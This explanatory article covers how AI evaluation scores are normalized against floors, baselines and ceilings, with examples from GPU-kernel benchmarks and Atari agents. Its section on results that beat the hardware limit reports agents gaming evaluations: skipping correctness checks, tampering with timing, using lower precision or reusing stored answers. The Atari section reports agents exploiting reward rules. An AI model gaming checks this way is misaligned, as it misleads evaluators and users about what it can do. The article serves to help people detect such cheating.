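# Reporting AI evaluation results against known ceilings and optimal baselines

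## What a score means: floors, baselines and ceilings

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks, grades its output and reports a number, such as questions answered correctly, points won in a game or seconds a program takes to run. Developers use these numbers to compare models, and governments and customers use them to judge what a model can do. They can conclude very little from the number alone. They also need to know what a system with no ability would score and what the best possible system would score. Reports often leave out the best possible score.

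The dice game Yahtzee shows how much that omission can matter. A player fills thirteen boxes on a scorecard, rolling five dice up to three times for each box. Pape (2026), in *Yahtzee*, describes a neural network that learned the solitaire game by playing against nobody but the dice, and that averaged 241.78 points over 100,000 games. Is that good? The rules allow a total of 1,575, which makes 242 look feeble. But a score of 1,575 takes thirteen five-of-a-kinds in a row, and no strategy can make the dice fall that way. In 1999 Verhoeff computed the average score under ideal play, and it is 254.59. So the network was about 5% short of the best that any player can do. A rival averaging 10% more than Pape's network would need 266 points a game, which is impossible. (Pape's abstract calls 241.78 a median, but the results table lists it as a mean, and only a mean belongs next to 254.59.)

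Knowing the best possible play also helps show where a system loses points. Yahtzee awards a 35-point bonus for scoring well in the upper half of the scorecard. The ideal player earns it in 68% of games and the network in 25%, so the network loses about 15 points a game on the bonus. Its total shortfall is only 12.81 points, so it must score about 2 points more than the ideal player on the rest of the game.

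The 241.78 is a *raw score*, the number an evaluation produces before any rescaling. The 254.59 is an *optimum*, a best value that someone has proved or computed exactly. Most tasks have no known optimum, so evaluators use the *best known result*, the best value anyone has reached so far. A *ceiling* is the best value a system can reach on a task, or the value used as such in a report. It can be a proven optimum or a rough estimate, and some estimates are much more reliable than others. *Headroom* is the distance between a result and the ceiling, here 12.81 points.

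The *floor* is the score a trivial system gets by guessing, playing at random or doing nothing. It is usually higher than the worst possible score. For example, the lowest Yahtzee total the rules allow is 5, but a player who filled boxes at random would nearly always beat it. A *baseline* is whatever system or starting solution a report compares the result with. It can be far better than the floor, for example if it is last year's best model. A *human reference* is a human score that anchors a scale. It needs a stated population, statistic and set of test conditions, because a novice's average score and a champion's best score are very different.

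*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends baselines such as human performance because they show whether a score such as 10% is strong or poor. Government AI institutes wrote the guide for outside evaluators.

### Agents, and scores with no obvious top

The same guide defines a capability evaluation as a set of tasks that measures what a model can do in some area. Other tests measure how a model tends to behave. An agent evaluation measures an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser, acts in a loop and chooses how to complete a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's result depends on both the model and its harness, the program that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls.

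A multiple-choice test appears to have a ceiling of 100%, but the raw score on an agent task is often a sum of money, a running time or a count of points, and nobody has worked out the best possible value. For this reason, *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents control their own running time, never reports percentages for two of its benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that many systems attempt). On ALE-Bench each problem has its own units, and on YC-Bench the score is the agent's final funds. Avoiding percentages seems right here, since they would have required an invented maximum.

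Comparing systems with each other doesn't show how close any of them came to the best possible score. On *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated business and are scored on their total assets at the end of the year, the top model finished with 1,264 times as much as the bottom one. That ratio would be the same whether the top model had captured nearly all the available profit or a hundredth of it.

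A baseline helps more, but the verdict depends on which baseline the reader uses. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated startup for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash. Three models finished with more than $1 million, so they look competent compared with the starting balance, but a rule-based program with no language model finished ahead of every model tested. The program's result is not a ceiling either, but it shows that the ceiling is at least that high.

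Some benchmarks come with a strong reference score. For Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year of running a vending machine business, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. On *RetailBench* (2026), a simulated shop, the best language model ended with a net worth of 24,351, which is 19% of the 131,510 reached by a hand-written "oracle" policy. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap an agent could close. The oracle reads simulator data that the agents never see, so part of the gap may be impossible to close without that data. But the oracle isn't necessarily optimal either, and better rules might score higher.

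### One improvement, five numbers

Suppose a test has four choices per question, so guessing gets 25%. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong on one question in ten. Real benchmarks do have wrong answers in their keys. A solver that picks the right answer every time then scores 90%. A new model scores 70% on this test, and its predecessor scored 50%.

| Question | Arithmetic | Answer |
|---|---|---|
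| How many more questions in a hundred does the new model get right? | 70 − 50 | 20 points |
| How many times as many does it get right? | 70 / 50 | 1.4 |
| What share of the old model's errors has gone? | (50 − 30) / 50 | 40% |
| What share of the remaining gap to the ceiling has it closed? | (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) | half |
| Where does each model stand between guessing and a perfect solver? | (50 − 25) / (90 − 25) and (70 − 25) / (90 − 25) | 38% and 69% |

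All five are correct. A headline writer could pick any of them.

A user of the model would notice the 20-point gain, at least if their questions resemble the test. The ratio of 1.4 is harder to defend, because guessing alone would have produced part of the old model's 50%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores raises the ratio to 1.8.

The 40% cut in errors has a similar fault, because it ignores the ceiling. Of the old model's fifty errors per hundred questions, ten come from mistakes in the answer key, and getting better at the subject can't remove them. If we exclude those ten from both models' totals, errors fall from 40 to 20, a 50% cut. This figure is the *gap closed*, the share of the distance from baseline to ceiling that a result covers. The original error cut is the same calculation with the ceiling assumed to be 100%.

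The last row gives *normalized scores*. On this test, a model's normalized score is the share of questions it would know the answers to if it guessed blindly at the others. A model that knows a share *k* scores 90% on the questions it knows and 25% on the rest, for a total of 0.90*k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), or 0.25 + 0.65*k*. Solving for *k* gives the normalized score. The old model scores like one that knows 38% of the material, and the new one like one that knows 69%. Real models also rule out one or two options and guess among the rest, so this interpretation isn't literally true, but it is much closer to what people want from a test than the raw 50% and 70%.

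The same value of gap closed can represent different amounts of improvement. A model that goes from 80% to 85% on this test has also closed half of its remaining gap, but with a quarter as many new correct answers. Reports that give gap closed should therefore include the raw scores.

To score 95% on this test, a system would have to match the answer key on some questions where the key is wrong. The most likely explanation for such a score is that the key was in the system's training data.

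### The general formula

The arithmetic in the last row works for any task with two anchors:

normalized score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A system at the floor gets 0 and a system at the ceiling gets 1, or 100%. Authors choose different floors and ceilings, and the choice can change the result a good deal. With 100% as the ceiling, the two models above would have gotten 33% and 60%.

Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page uses a simple scale to score agents that draw apartment floor plans from photographs, where 0 is the random result and 1 is a perfect plan. Anything worse than random also counts as 0, so the chart can't distinguish a system that performs at the random level from one that does worse.

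*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis et al., 2026) applies the formula to 26 long engineering tasks but uses the baseline as the floor. Its 0% is the working solution that the agent receives at the start, and its 100% is an estimate of what current technology allows. Claude Fable 5.2's leading score of 54.6% therefore means that it closed 54.6% of the gap between the two on average, not that it solved 54.6% of the tasks or reached 54.6% of human ability. The paper warns against reading scores as percentages of human ability, and adds that some of its ceilings may be out of reach and that agents may exceed others.

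*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale with three reference points to score agents that try to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value the metric allows scores 1. The strongest system averaged 0.250, which is about 17% of the way from the original algorithm to the maximum, rather than a quarter. The original algorithm already scores 0.1, so the system gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.9.

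The same formula works for costs, times and error rates, where lower is better, but the "floor" is then the higher number and the "ceiling" the lower one. Suppose a simple policy costs $100,000, the best possible policy $60,000 and an agent $70,000. The agent's score is (70 − 100) / (60 − 100) = 0.75, which means it has made three quarters of the possible saving. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), in which agents choose order sizes and routes, reverses both subtractions to avoid the minus signs, which gives the same value. Its upper reference is an oracle that has the same observations as the agent but also knows the rules by which the simulated world changes. Scores above 1 still occur because 1 marks the oracle's average cost, and a lucky agent can beat the best average policy in a single run. Scores below 0 occur when an agent spends more than the simple policy.

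The formula assumes that equal steps in the raw score are equal steps in quality, which is sometimes false. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words, and 1 means certainty. On one of Chi and colleagues' tasks, an improvement from 53.4 to 16.2 closes 71% of the distance to 1. But perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction error, so it greatly stretches the bad end of the scale. The error itself, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls from 3.98 to 2.79, closing 30% of the distance to 0. Chi and colleagues rightly use the 30% figure, because the logarithm puts this task on the same footing as their others. Both figures come from the same two models and the same ceiling, so it's worth asking what scale a percentage was computed on.

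### The same formula in other fields

Weather forecasters were normalizing scores this way long before AI evaluators were. A forecast *skill score* is commonly 1 − (the forecast's error / the error of a simple reference), where the reference might be the historical average for the date. This is the lower-is-better formula with a ceiling of zero error. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that matches the reference scores 0, and one that does worse than the reference scores below 0.

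Psychologists and medical researchers use Cohen's kappa to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so its floor is chance agreement and its ceiling is perfect agreement.

Physics teachers use the *normalized gain*, which Hake introduced to compare courses whose students start from different levels. It is (score after − score before) / (100% − score before), which is the gap closed with the class's own first test as the baseline. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) lists several complaints about it, including that it can never rise above 1 but can fall without limit. A student who goes from 80% to 90% gains 0.5, but one who drops from 90% to 80% loses 1.0. After a perfect first test, any drop counts as minus infinity. Critics also say that the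 measure is biased by the score on the first test, which it was meant to correct for. This is still disputed, and *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) reports Coletta and colleagues' reply that the apparent bias may come from leaving out other causes, such as students' reasoning ability.

The arithmetic complaint also applies to AI benchmarks when the baseline is close to the ceiling, because one bad run can then produce a large negative score and lower the average. Cole and colleagues avoid this by counting every result below the baseline as 0 and every result above the ceiling as 1. As a result, an agent that made the starting solution much worse gets the same score as one that left it alone.

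## Why improvement ratios mislead: the case of faster GPU code

A GPU kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. A large AI model runs as a long sequence of kernels, so faster kernels make it cheaper to train and use, and developers now use AI agents to write them. Reports on this work usually give a speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one. Kernels are a good case for examining speedup ratios because, unlike most agent tasks, they have a performance ceiling that anyone can estimate from a chip's data sheet.

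A speedup depends as much on the old code as on the new. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems. The usual procedure compares a model's kernels with PyTorch, the standard software library for AI models, in its default mode. On problems that chain several operations together, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.67 times PyTorch's speed. That average fell to 0.88 when PyTorch was також run with a one-line setting that sends matrix arithmetic to the chip's fastest circuits at slightly lower precision. Averages of speedups in this field are geometric means, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. GPT-5.5 does have some skill at writing kernels, since it averaged 1.63 on the same group of problems with a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default.

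In another example, *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of kernels written by Amazon's system was 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's automatic compiler, run on Amazon's own machines, and 4.47 times as fast as a benchmark's official baseline. The compiler's code takes about 2.11 times as long to run as the official baseline, and Amazon's chips ran at a higher clock speed, which adds a factor of 1.19. Multiplying 4.47 by those two factors gives 11.2. The paper's headline speedup of 4.40 covers a slightly different set of kernels and is also measured against the official baseline, which seems the right choice.

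Very slow reference code can produce enormous ratios. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists seven test cases on which a new kernel's run time varied by no more than 2%. The kernel's speedup over the PyTorch reference ranged from 1,175x to 1,958x on these cases, almost entirely because the reference took longer on some than on others.

A kernel's speedup also depends on which GPU it runs on. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), the typical kernel's speedup on its best GPU was 2.15 times its speedup on its worst, and in one case it was 21 times. The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch was 18% on one GPU model and 76% on another.

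### Working out the hardware limit

The *hardware limit* is the shortest time in which a given chip could do a computation. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the KernelBench benchmark, calculates this limit for multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100.

The first step is to count the arithmetic operations. Each of the result's 4096² entries takes 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, operations. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.

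The second step is to count the data the chip has to move. It reads two matrices from main memory and writes one back. At 2 bytes per number, that is 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 96 MB. The memory can move 3.35 terabytes a second, so the transfer takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the limit is the larger of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds. For other operations, the time to move data sets the limit. Adding the same two matrices would move the same 96 MB but require only 17 million additions, so it would take at least 0.029 milliseconds however efficient the arithmetic.

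The lab calls the 0.138 figure very conservative. The figure excludes kernel launch time and is calculated as if the arithmetic circuits were always busy and every number were fetched only once, so good real code takes longer. Launch time matters most for tiny tasks. The first version of KernelBench had dozens of problems that ran in microseconds, where the launch could take longer than the work, so the lab enlarged them until most took between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

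### Two speedups compared with the limit

Suppose two teams each speed up this matrix multiplication. Team A starts with slow code and cuts the time from 13.8 to 1.38 milliseconds. Team B starts with good code and cuts the time from 0.276 to 0.145 milliseconds.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup (old time / new time) | 10 | 1.9 |
| Largest possible speedup (old time / limit) | 100 | 2 |
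| Distance from the limit (new time / limit) | 10 | 1.05 |
| Gap closed | 91% | 95% |

Team A reports the larger speedup, but its code still takes ten times as long as the limit, while Team B's is within about 5% of it. Anyone who needed to multiply matrices would choose Team B's code, which is more than nine times as fast. Team B could never have reported a tenfold speedup, because its starting code took only twice as long as the limit.

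Gap closed, the measure from the previous section, doesn't fix this, because a weak baseline inflates a normalized score as well as a speedup. Team A closed 91% of its gap and Team B 95%, which makes them look about equally good. But Team A's old code was so slow that almost any competent rewrite would have removed most of the gap. Team A's remaining gap is 1.24 milliseconds, which is small next to the original 13.66 but nine times the limit itself.

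Taking logarithms helps here, as it did with perplexity, because the speedup multiplied by the remaining distance always equals the baseline's distance from the limit. For Team A, this is 10 × 10 = 100. On a logarithmic scale, Team A has come half of the way to the limit and Team B 93%.

An even simpler option is to report the distance from the limit directly. *CUDABench* (2026) scores a kernel by dividing its speed by the highest speed the chip allows for that computation, which would give Team A 10% and Team B 95%. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) also measures kernels against a hardware limit, calculated separately for each problem. Such scores don't include a baseline, so they can't show whether the new code improves on what engineers already had. Readers need both the speedup and the distance from the limit, or the three running times used to calculate them.

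### SOL-ExecBench

NVIDIA released a benchmark built around hardware limits in March 2026. Its name, SOL-ExecBench, comes from "speed of light", which is what chip engineers call the hardware limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 124 AI models that handle language, images, sound and video, and had a language model extract 7,400 pieces of computation from them. They chose and tested 235 of these as public problems:

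- 94 single operations (called L1)
- 82 larger blocks that combine several operations (L2)
- 33 problems with low-precision numbers (Quantization)
- 26 problems from an earlier benchmark, FlashInfer-Bench

All of them run on NVIDIA's B200 chip, and most have 16 versions with different input sizes. A kernel that gives wrong output scores 0, however fast it is.

A program called SOLAR derives the limits in three stages. It first runs the PyTorch reference code and records every operation and the size of every array. It then rewrites each operation in a standard mathematical notation and uses this to count the arithmetic and the data. Finally, it divides each count by the B200's corresponding peak rate and takes the larger time, as in the matrix example. When a problem chains several operations, SOLAR counts only the data that must enter or leave the chip, because a good kernel can keep intermediate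 results on the chip. One problem, part of the attention layer of the language model Jamba, involves about 126 MB of data and has a limit of 0.06 milliseconds.

The score for a correct kernel is:

score = (baseline time − limit) / [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The score approaches 0 as kernels get slower. It depends only on the share of the gap closed, *g*, and equals 1 / (2 − *g*). Unlike *g*, the score can't fall below zero.

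Lin and colleagues ran their own AI agents on all 235 problems. For every problem and input size, they compared the kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its distance from the limit. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel could be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still more than 10 times slower than the limit.

This is because the PyTorch references differ so much in quality. If they were all equally far from their limits, doubling a kernel's speed would always halve the remaining distance, and the correlation would be −1. In practice, a large speedup may come from excellent new code or from poor old code, and you can't tell which from the ratio alone.

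The paper's other statistical argument is weaker. Lin and colleagues report that their score has a correlation of 0.98 with the share of the gap closed, compared with 0.81 for speedup, and they take this as support for the score. But the score is calculated from the same three times as gap closed, and it falls short of a perfect correlation only because 1 / (2 − *g*) is a curve. (They also write that kernels with a threefold speedup closed anywhere from under 20% to over 80% of the gap. The lower figure can't be right for any single test case, because removing two thirds of the running time closes at least two thirds of the gap.)

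The agents' median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap. Medians ranged from 0.688 on the single operations to 0.789 on the FlashInfer-Bench problems. In this scoring, 0.5 is the speed of the PyTorch reference, which the NVIDIA team wrote to be readable and didn't expect to be fast. The team then made the agents' kernels the benchmark's new baseline, so the same code that had scored 0.732 now scores 0.5.

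Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had a group of agents work on the same 235 problems for three weeks. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) reports a median score of 0.56. This isn't comparable with the median of 0.732, and the lower score doesn't mean a worse result, because Cursor's 0.5 mark was PyTorch code that an agent had already optimized.

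Cursor's headline was the 38% average speedup, which doesn't show how close each kernel came to its limit. One kernel described in its post was 84% faster than its baseline and scored 0.97, so it had almost reached the limit. Another was 39% faster and scored 0.58. A steady 39% speedup scores at least 0.58 however far away the limit is, so the second kernel was probably still many times slower than it could be. Cursor did publish the median score next to the speedup, and wrote that the score left significant room for improvement.

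Even a kernel near its limit may not speed up the whole system much. The 84% speedup made a language model begin its answers only about 3% sooner, because that operation accounts for 2–5% of the work of processing a prompt.

### Weaknesses of the limits and the score

SOL-ExecBench's limits aren't tight, so even the best possible kernel may fall well short of them. Real chips slow down when they get hot or reach a power cap. They also have limited fast on-chip memory, and when the data doesn't fit, the chip has to fetch some of it more than once. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) found that accounting for realistic memory removes more than half of the apparent room for improvement on KernelBench. For single operations, ordinary PyTorch takes 4.3 times as long as the limit that assumes unlimited on-chip memory, but only 1.9 times as long as the limit that assumes a realistic amount.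 For chains of operations, the figures are 21.6 and 10.5.

A limit can also be too high, in which case legitimate code can beat it. This can happen because a hardware limit always applies to a particular method at a particular precision. The count of 137 billion operations is for the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices, and mathematicians have known since 1969 that other methods need fewer. Huang and colleagues found a simpler example in one of DeepSeek's language models, where multiplying a chain of matrices in the best order takes half as much arithmetic as going from left to right. Chips also do 16-bit arithmetic faster than 32-bit arithmetic, so a limit for one doesn't apply to the other.

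The baseline is a second weakness. NVIDIA hasn't released the baseline code, but according to Qu and colleagues it now publishes the baseline times, so outsiders can check the arithmetic of a score but can't inspect the code behind it. NVIDIA may also replace the baselines as better ones appear, so scores from different versions of the benchmark may not be comparable. At least one baseline must be very poor, because Amazon's kernel for that problem is 1,062 times as fast.

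The third weakness is that equal time savings raise the score by different amounts. Suppose the limit is 50 milliseconds and the baseline is 100. Cutting the time from 100 to 75 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.67, while cutting it from 75 to 50 raises the score from 0.67 to 1, which is twice the gain.

When the baseline is far from the limit, scores bunch together near the top. Team A would score 0.92 and Team B 0.95. If Team A doubled its speed again, it would gain only 0.04. For this reason, Qu and colleagues mostly had their agents maximize speedup instead of the score.

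The benchmark's leaderboards in autumn 2026 show the effect on real results. Amazon's system led three of the four in November, and the system described in *ForgeKernel* (2026) led the fourth at the end of October. Qu and colleagues also give the approximate speedup of a perfect kernel on each board. Dividing that by the speedup achieved gives how many times faster the code could still become.

| Board | Leading system | Score | Speedup | Speedup of a perfect kernel | Remaining distance |
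|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Amazon | 0.823 | 4.04 | about 10 | 2.5 times the limit |
| L2 | Amazon | 0.819 | 3.62 | about 10 | 2.8 times |
| Quantization | Amazon | 0.910 | 9.19 | about 38 | 4.1 times |
| FlashInfer-Bench | ForgeKernel | 0.815 | 5.54 | about 29 | 5.2 times |

The Quantization board has the highest score and the largest speedup, yet its kernels are further from the limit than those on L1 and L2. The L2 and FlashInfer-Bench scores are almost the same, but the remaining distance is nearly twice as large on FlashInfer-Bench. Some of that distance may be impossible to close, since the limits aren't tight. Still, the last column is more useful than the scores for deciding where to put more effort.

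### Results that beat the limit

A kernel that seems to run faster than the hardware limit is suspect. In its matrix example, the Scaling Intelligence Lab says something is wrong if a kernel takes less than 0.138 milliseconds. The kernel may be skipping part of the work, the timer may be faulty, or someone may have miscalculated the limit. A 95% score on a test whose answer key is only 90% correct is a similar warning sign.

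Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, would have benefited from such a check in February 2025, when it announced its AI CUDA Engineer system. Clark quotes the company's claim of kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's in *Import AI 401*. Sakana AI's paper reported a smaller typical gain. The system improved 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52, although on some tasks the speedup was 50 or more. One kernel had a listed speedup of 150.

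Outsiders soon tried the code, and one found that it ran three times slower than the baseline, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a news report. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have made the company stop and think. The system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some of its kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologized, strengthened its tests and promised a revised paper, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

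Readers can use the limit to check claims like these, because no real speedup can exceed the baseline time divided by the limit. For Team B's starting code that maximum is 2, so a claim of 150 would be false, and readers could tell without running the kernel. The check requires the baseline's actual running time, which is another reason to publish times as well as ratios.

Cheating of this kind is common when agents optimize for speed. NVIDIA's team rejected 589 (14.5%) of its agents' submissions to SOL-ExecBench. The largest group, 259 kernels, used lower-precision arithmetic than the problem required. Others interfered with the timing or reused stored answers. The team caught these submissions with automatic checks while the code ran and with a language model that reviewed the code.

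The hardware limit alone would probably have missed many of these. If a legitimate kernel is 20 times slower than the limit, an agent can double its speed by cheating and the result will still look plausible. A time below the limit is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but we can't infer from a slower time that the kernel is legitimate. Zhang and colleagues found that correctness tests can also miss cheating. One kernel with a reported 374-fold speedup had passed the standard tests without doing any of the required computation. Stricter tests removed most such cases, but when the researchers examined the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, they found four more cases of cheating.

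Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, combined the limit with other checks. They flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than its limit, which they calculated for 16-bit arithmetic so that kernels using it legitimately wouldn't be flagged. They also had a language model judge whether each kernel did the work expected of it. Without this filtering, they estimate, their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. The researchers also saved money by stopping work on problems whose kernels were already close to the limit or had stopped improving. This used 19–43% fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and kept at least 95% of the speedup.

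Some kernels beat the limit without breaking any rule. One KernelBench problem includes a large matrix multiplication, but its later steps always reduce the result to zero. A program that skips the multiplication and writes zeros is correct for every input, and it runs far faster than a limit based on the sizes of the arrays. Hari and colleagues dropped the problem from their tests. In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues review both the kernel and the limit whenever a kernel beats the limit. The Scaling Intelligence Lab is suspicious even of a kernel that exactly matches the limit, because real code nearly always loses some time to delays that the calculation leaves out.

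## Normalized scores and the Atari games

Kernel writers can calculate a performance ceiling from a chip's data sheet, but few video games have a known maximum score. Pong ends at 21 points, but a good player of Video Pinball can keep scoring for hours, and nobody has worked out the best possible total. Researchers who test AI agents on old Atari games therefore set 100% at a human player's score, so some agents score thousands of percent and are still far behind the best human players.

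The games ran on the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets AI systems play more than 60 of them on an ordinary computer, and many papers use a standard set of 57. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a neural network that learned to play 49 of the games by reinforcement learning (trial and error with the game's points as the reward). DQN received only the screen image and the score, and used the same design and settings for every game.

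DQN's developers normalized its score on each of 49 Atari games, with random play as 0% and a professional games tester's score as 100%. Researchers call the result the *human-normalized score*. An average of the raw scores would have meant little, because games scored in the thousands would have outweighed one that stops at 21.

The tester practiced each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off and no pausing or saving. So the 100% mark is one person's average after a short practice. Researchers don't agree on what to call that level. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls it a beginner baseline, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "expert" for scores by professional testers.

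### Three games on one scale

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists game-by-game scores for many agents, including GDI-H3, which Fan and two coauthors published the same year. The table shows GDI-H3's scores on three games, with the world records that Toromanoff and colleagues found on the Twin Galaxies website in 2019.

| | Pong | Video Pinball | Montezuma's Revenge |
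|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human reference | 14.6 | 17,668 | 4,753 |
| World record | 21 | 89,218,328 | 1,219,200 |
| GDI-H3 | 21 | 978,190 | 2,500 |
| GDI-H3 with the human reference as 100% | 118% | 5,537% | 53% |
| GDI-H3 with the world record as 100% | 100% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and the game ends when one side reaches 21, so the maximum score is 21. GDI-H3 achieves this maximum, which gives a normalized score of (21 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or 118%. In a mean over 57 games, going from random to perfect play in Pong adds only about 2 percentage points.

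The highest possible percentage depends on how much of the available range the human reference covered, so a game with a low maximum score can still allow a high percentage. Boxing stops at 100 points, but the human reference is 12.1, so a perfect game scores 832%. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, random play loses by 18.6 points on average and the human reference lost by 16.4. That 2.2-point difference counts as 100%, so GDI-H3's 24-point win comes to 1,936%.

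The human reference score also varies between papers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses 12.1 for Boxing and credits the figure to DQN's developers. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) uses 9.6, with −1.5 for random play, which gives a perfect game a normalized score of 914%.

Video Pinball has no practical maximum, so its human-normalized score can grow almost without limit. GDI-H3 scored 55 times as much as the human reference but only about a ninetieth of the world record. The percentage also depends heavily on the score used for random play, which Fan lists as 0 and Toromanoff and colleagues list as 15,721. With the higher figure, the human reference beats random play by only 1,947 points, and GDI-H3's 5,537% becomes about 49,400%.

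One such number can make up most of an average. When Toromanoff and colleagues converted the world records to human-normalized scores, the mean was 99,300% and the median was 4,400%. Their table has both a human reference score and a record for 54 games, and Video Pinball alone accounts for about 85% of the mean. Replacing that game's random score with Fan's value of 0 would cut the mean to about 24,000% and leave the median unchanged.

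Montezuma's Revenge is hard for a different reason. The player explores a maze of rooms and has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Random play earns no points, so a system that learns from points gets almost no feedback. Rainbow, a 2017 agent that added six improvements to DQN, scored 384, and some later agents scored 0. But failing at this game hardly affects an agent's mean normalized score. If GDI-H3 had scored 0 instead of 2,500, its 57-game mean would have dropped by less than 1 percentage point.

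GDI-H3's mean human-normalized score across 57 Atari games was 9,621%, and 41% of that comes from one game, James Bond. The human reference score in that game is only 274 points above random play, so GDI-H3's score of 620,780 normalizes to 226,717%. The mean of the other 56 games is 5,744%.

### World records as the upper anchor

Toromanoff and colleagues argued that beating the tester does not make an agent superhuman. They proposed replacing the tester's score in the formula with the world record. A world record is a best known result rather than an optimum, but it is usually much closer to the ceiling than the tester's score. They had records for 58 of the 61 games they tested, although they had to estimate a few from other information, such as the distance a player had driven in the racing game Enduro.

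Toromanoff and colleagues also had to change the limit on playing time. Most recent papers stopped each game after 30 minutes, and some after five. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Several leading agents had almost identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because they had all run out of time. People, by contrast, had set their records over several hours. The researchers' test procedure, SABER, lets a game run for up to 100 hours. It stops early only if the agent goes five minutes without scoring, because a bug in the emulator makes some games hang forever.

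SABER also keeps several stricter rules that other researchers had already proposed. For example, the emulator randomly repeats an agent's actions a quarter of the time, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing one long sequence of moves. With a 30-minute limit, these earlier rules together lowered Rainbow's median from 4.20% of the way to the record, based on its originally published scores, to 2.61%. That drop is almost as large as the gain from DQN to Rainbow, which was 1.8 points when both agents trained under the same rules.

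Toromanoff and colleagues then tested an improved agent of their own, Rainbow-IQN, with different time limits:

| Time limit | Median | Mean | Records beaten, out of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| None (SABER) | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

On half the games, the best agent at the time got no more than about 3% of the way from random play to the record. On the human-normalized scale, the original Rainbow had a median of about 200%. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, so the researchers counted each as 200% of the record. Those three games account for a third of the mean in the last row.

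Comparing scores with the records also revealed failures that were easy to miss on the human scale. A perfect game of Bowling scores 300, but the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. This happened because a common training shortcut counts every reward as at most 1 point, so a big reward at the end of the game counted no more than a single pin. In Bank Heist, the agent collected the same bonus over and over until time ran out.

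Fan agrees with using world records but wants to keep the 30-minute limit, partly because some agents go around in circles forever in Kangaroo and partly because a good agent should score quickly. The limit makes testing easier, but it is unfair to compare a 30-minute score with a record that took hours. But agents get far more practice than people do. Fan calculates that DeepMind's Agent57 trained on the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play.

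### Higher means and unbroken records

Agent57, published in 2020, beat the human reference on all 57 games, but agents still had room to improve when measured against world records. A year later, Fan counted at least 35 world records that the leading agents hadn't reached. GDI-H3 had reached the most of these agents, with at most 22 of the 57.

Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) raised the count of broken records to 24 in *Learnable Behavior Control*, with an agent called LBC whose mean human-normalized score was 10,078%. Rainbow's published scores give a mean of 874% and beat 2 of 58 records. LBC's mean was more than eleven times Rainbow's, but it still fell short of the record in 33 of the 57 games. The count of 24 is also a little generous, because Fan's definition of a broken record includes ties, such as a perfect 21 in Pong.

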